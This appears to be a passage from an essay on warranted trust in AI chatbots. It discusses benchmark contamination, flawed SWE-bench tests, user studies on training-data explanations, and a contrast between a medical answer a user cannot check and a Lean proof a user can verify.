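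Every question also belongs to several groups at once. A chatbot might correctly answer 95% of health questions, 85% of questions about drug interactions and 60% of health questions in Welsh. Philosophers call the difficulty of choosing the right group the generality problem. A Welsh speaker asking about a drug interaction would be wrong to rely on the 95% figure, but the company may publish no other.

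### New tests and direct checks

Testers can limit contamination by writing new questions after a model's training has finished or by keeping the questions private. OpenAI now recommends SWE-bench Pro, in which it found fewer and milder signs of contamination. It also supports privately written tests such as GDPval, for which experts write the tasks and trained reviewers grade the answers, though this costs more than running an automatic test. A new question can still repeat an old problem in different words, as Spiesberger and colleagues' results show, and the provider of a closed model receives every question a tester sends it.

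Users can also write their own tests, though showing that the error rate is low takes many questions. Someone who gets 300 correct answers in a row can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, if the questions are a random sample of those she will ask and the model stays the same.

The best evidence comes from outputs that a user can check directly, because the three conditions then no longer matter. If a model solves an equation, for example, the user can substitute the answer and see whether the two sides match. But the check has to be sound. OpenAI examined 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that one of its models often failed and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. For 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details of the original fix, so they could reject correct repairs. The flaws affected 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, so a model without inside knowledge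 would struggle to score much above 84%.

### Whether users benefit from disclosure

Even if warranted trust depends on hidden facts, publishing them may not be enough to secure it. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has long argued that people need evidence they can assess in order to place trust intelligently, and that more information may only confuse them. Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* (2016) makes a related argument about algorithms. It describes ten limits of transparency and argues that seeing inside a system is not the same as understanding it or being able to govern it.

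Anik and Bunt (2021), in *Data-Centric Explanations*, designed a screen that answers questions about a system's training data, such as how the developers collected it and what problems it may have. Of the 17 people they interviewed, 16 said such information could affect their trust. But the two machine-learning experts among them worried that other people would misunderstand it, and one thought that listing known problems would provoke complaints even about a fair system.

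In a second study, Anik and Bunt showed 27 people explanations for four imaginary systems. Participants said the explanations affected their trust and mattered most for important decisions, and those without technical expertise found them clear and useful. Both studies were small, and because they relied mainly on what people said, they cannot establish whether the explanations helped anyone tell a good system from a bad one.

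Chen and Sundar (2023), in *Is this AI trained on Credible Data?*, came closer to testing that. They showed 430 people a prototype image classifier and varied the quality of the labels in its training data and whether its results were racially biased. People who saw high-quality labels considered the training data more credible and therefore trusted the system more, but not when its results were biased. According to Penn State's summary, some aspects of their trust fell in that case while others remained high.

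Trust therefore depended partly on how well the system worked, as warranted trust should. But good labels increased trust through what the screen showed, so a company could get the same increase by making a false claim about its labels, which users cannot check.

*Exploring Practitioner Perspectives on Training Data Attribution Explanations* (2023), based on interviews with ten practitioners, reports that end users are open to explanations that refer to training data but do not necessarily prioritize them. *Understanding and Mitigating the Negative Consequences of Training Dataset Explanations* (2023) and *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), both by Anik and Bunt, study the harm that such explanations can do.

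Disclosure can still help people who never read it. Expert opinion is one source of extrinsic trust, and experts can use a published corpus to find contaminated tests, as Spiesberger and colleagues did with Olmo's corpus. Users must then decide which experts to trust, but most people have more practice at that than at judging datasets.

### A medical answer and a proof from one model

A woman who takes lithium for bipolar disorder asks a chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a headache. It warns her that ibuprofen can raise the level of lithium in her blood and suggests asking a pharmacist about paracetamol. The advice is sound, but she cannot tell that from the answer, which might be worded just as confidently if it were wrong.

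The company reports that its model scored 90% on a medical exam. The woman does not know whether the exam questions were in the training data, or whether the model tested is the one that answered her. Exam questions also tend to include the relevant facts about the patient, but she did not think to mention her kidney disease.

Medicine has long relied on treatments that nobody fully understands, such as lithium, which psychiatrists have prescribed for decades. Clinical trials justify this. In *Can We Test AI Like We Test Drugs?*, Ratti and Zuchowski examine the idea of modelling standards for machine learning on the drug approval process. The comparison favours computational reliabilism, because a trial can show that a drug works without explaining how. But chatbot users have less assurance than patients, because a chatbot may change overnight, whereas every tablet contains the same compound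 as those in the trial. Regulators can also inspect a trial's records, while few outsiders can see how a chatbot's developer trained and tested it.

The woman's best option is to read the leaflet that came with her lithium or ask a pharmacist. If either confirms the warning, she has good reason to believe it, whatever the model was trained on.

A mathematician asks the same model to prove a lemma in the proof-checking language Lean. The first two attempts fail, and Lean accepts the third. She has very good reason to believe the result, even though she knows no more than the patient does about the model or its training data.

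| Hidden fact | Effect on the medical answer | Effect on the checked proof |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the test questions were in the corpus | Changes how much the exam score is worth | None |
| Which model answered | Changes whether the score applies at all | None |
| How well the corpus covers the subject | Changes the risk of an error that the patient cannot see | Changes only the chance of getting a proof |

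A mathematician who uses Lean to check a model's proof still has to check the formal statement herself and trust Lean. But if the proof is bad, Lean would reject it and she would have lost only time.

The hidden facts matter to her again when she asks something other than whether the proof is correct. Lean cannot show whether the model discovered the proof or had seen it in training. To judge whether the model will be able to prove her next lemma, she has to rely on its record, with the same gaps in her knowledge as the patient.
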